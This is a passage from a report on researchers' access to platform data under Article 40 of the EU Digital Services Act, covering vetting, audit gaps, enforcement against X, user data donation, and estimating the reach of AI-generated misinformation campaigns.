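Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act now gives researchers two ways to request data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of these platforms in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

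Under Article 40(12), researchers at universities and non-profit organisations can apply directly to a platform for public data, such as posts and their view counts.

Under Article 40(4), researchers can request data that isn't public. This is the route they would need for most of the proposed measurement, including unique viewers, the route of each view and viewers' countries. A national regulator first has to approve them as "vetted researchers". Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven criteria. Applicants must:

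- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose their funding
- protect the data
- show that the data they want are necessary and proportionate
- study systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to elections and public health
- publish their results free of charge

Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, makes the final decision on most of the large platforms because their European headquarters are in Ireland.

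The vetted route opened in late October 2025, and applicants have found it hard to use. *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes Goanta and Iamnitchi's request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened and were rejected nearly four months later for failing five of the seven criteria. They hadn't proved that they worked for universities, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator.

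Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller that Bruns (2026) reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Even after approval, a platform can appeal against a request or ask the regulator to change it.

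### What the public data leave out

Public data are easier to get, but they don't match what users see. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes an audit of Meta and TikTok's research tools. The auditors ran test accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections and saved every post the accounts were shown on Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed. They then searched for the same posts with the research tools.

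Meta's minimum follower count excluded 49.35% of the Instagram posts. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became inaccessible within weeks, and political posts disappeared at roughly twice that rate. Some of the posts that disappeared had already received millions of views, so a researcher who collected data a month after an election would miss some widely viewed posts.

The tools also left out much of the information about each post. TikTok supplied 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a user's browser, and Instagram supplied 100 of 236. The missing fields included labels for AI-generated content, which would have been useful even though most AI-generated posts aren't labeled.

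Test accounts don't behave exactly like people, so these percentages may not apply to the average user's feed. They still show that posts from small accounts, and posts that platforms later removed, are much less likely to appear in research data. Content farms that run hundreds of small pages are likely to produce both kinds of post.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers access to public data.

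In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these failures. X promised free access, faster decisions and terms of service that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data (collect it automatically from web pages). X has six months to carry out the plan. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had called the plan "overall inadequate", and Bekavac and Palmieri point out that it doesn't define how much data X must supply. The US government has announced that it will join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

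TikTok and Meta have faced less pressure. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced in October that both had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, but preliminary findings carry no fine. Meta's binding commitments of 30 November 2026 cover how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions.

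Enforcement has therefore focused on public data. It has improved researchers' chances of getting posts and view counts, but has not yet given them data on how many unique viewers a post had or how each view came about.

### Asking users for data

Researchers can also get data from users. European data protection law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them, and in a data donation study they pass that copy on to researchers. In a browser panel, volunteers install software that records the posts their browser shows them.

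Both methods follow people instead of posts, so they can show how often the same person sees a campaign, even if its posts come from hundreds of accounts. A browser panel can also record posts before a platform deletes them.

Small audiences are the main difficulty. In a country of 50 million adults, a representative panel of 2,000 would include about 80 people who saw the fake news clips in the earlier example, eight who saw the content farm's clips, and two or three who saw the partisan network's posts. If only the 5,000 people living below the dam saw the cracked-dam clip, there is an 82% chance that nobody in the panel saw it.

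Volunteers may also differ from people who refuse to take part, and half of the Facebook users in the 2016 survey refused. Browser software misses what people watch in phone apps, which is a serious gap for TikTok. Donated data can include app use, but only the details that the company chose to record and hand over.

User data are therefore most useful for studying large campaigns and checking platforms' figures. If a platform reports that 4% of adults saw a campaign, but 10% of a well-chosen panel did, one of the figures is probably wrong.

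### Privacy, cost and refusal

Platforms object that their data are too sensitive to share. Bekavac and Palmieri reply that X sold equivalent access to public data for $5,000 a month. This answers the objection well for public posts, but not for records of what individuals watched, which can reveal a person's health, religion or politics.

Most of the proposed measurement doesn't require such records. A platform could count the viewers of each campaign by country, route and number of exposures, and withhold any count small enough to identify someone. Meta has already produced counts of unique viewers for the study of 49 deceptive networks in the 2020 US election. Asking only for counts should also make it easier to show that a request is proportionate.

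The amount of work required is a stronger objection. If two people each spend 20 minutes checking a post, 3,000 posts take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that a vetted application also needs help from a university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff. A study of several platforms needs a separate application for each.

Researchers could save money by studying one subject on one platform in one country, but they should still include human-made posts. Without them, they would have no way to tell whether AI made a difference.

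Platforms' refusal to share data can bias results as well as delay them. LinkedIn, the only platform that gave Science Feedback a random sample, also had the least misinformation. If only platforms with little misinformation cooperate, studies that depend on cooperation will underestimate the problem.

Researchers who can't get every figure should report a range. Suppose a platform reveals how many people saw each of the content farm's clips, but not how many saw more than one. If the most popular clip had 30,000 viewers and the counts for all the clips add up to 600,000, the farm reached between 30,000 and 600,000 people. That range is enough to show that the fake news clips reached more people than the farm did, but not whether the farm reached more people than the partisan network.
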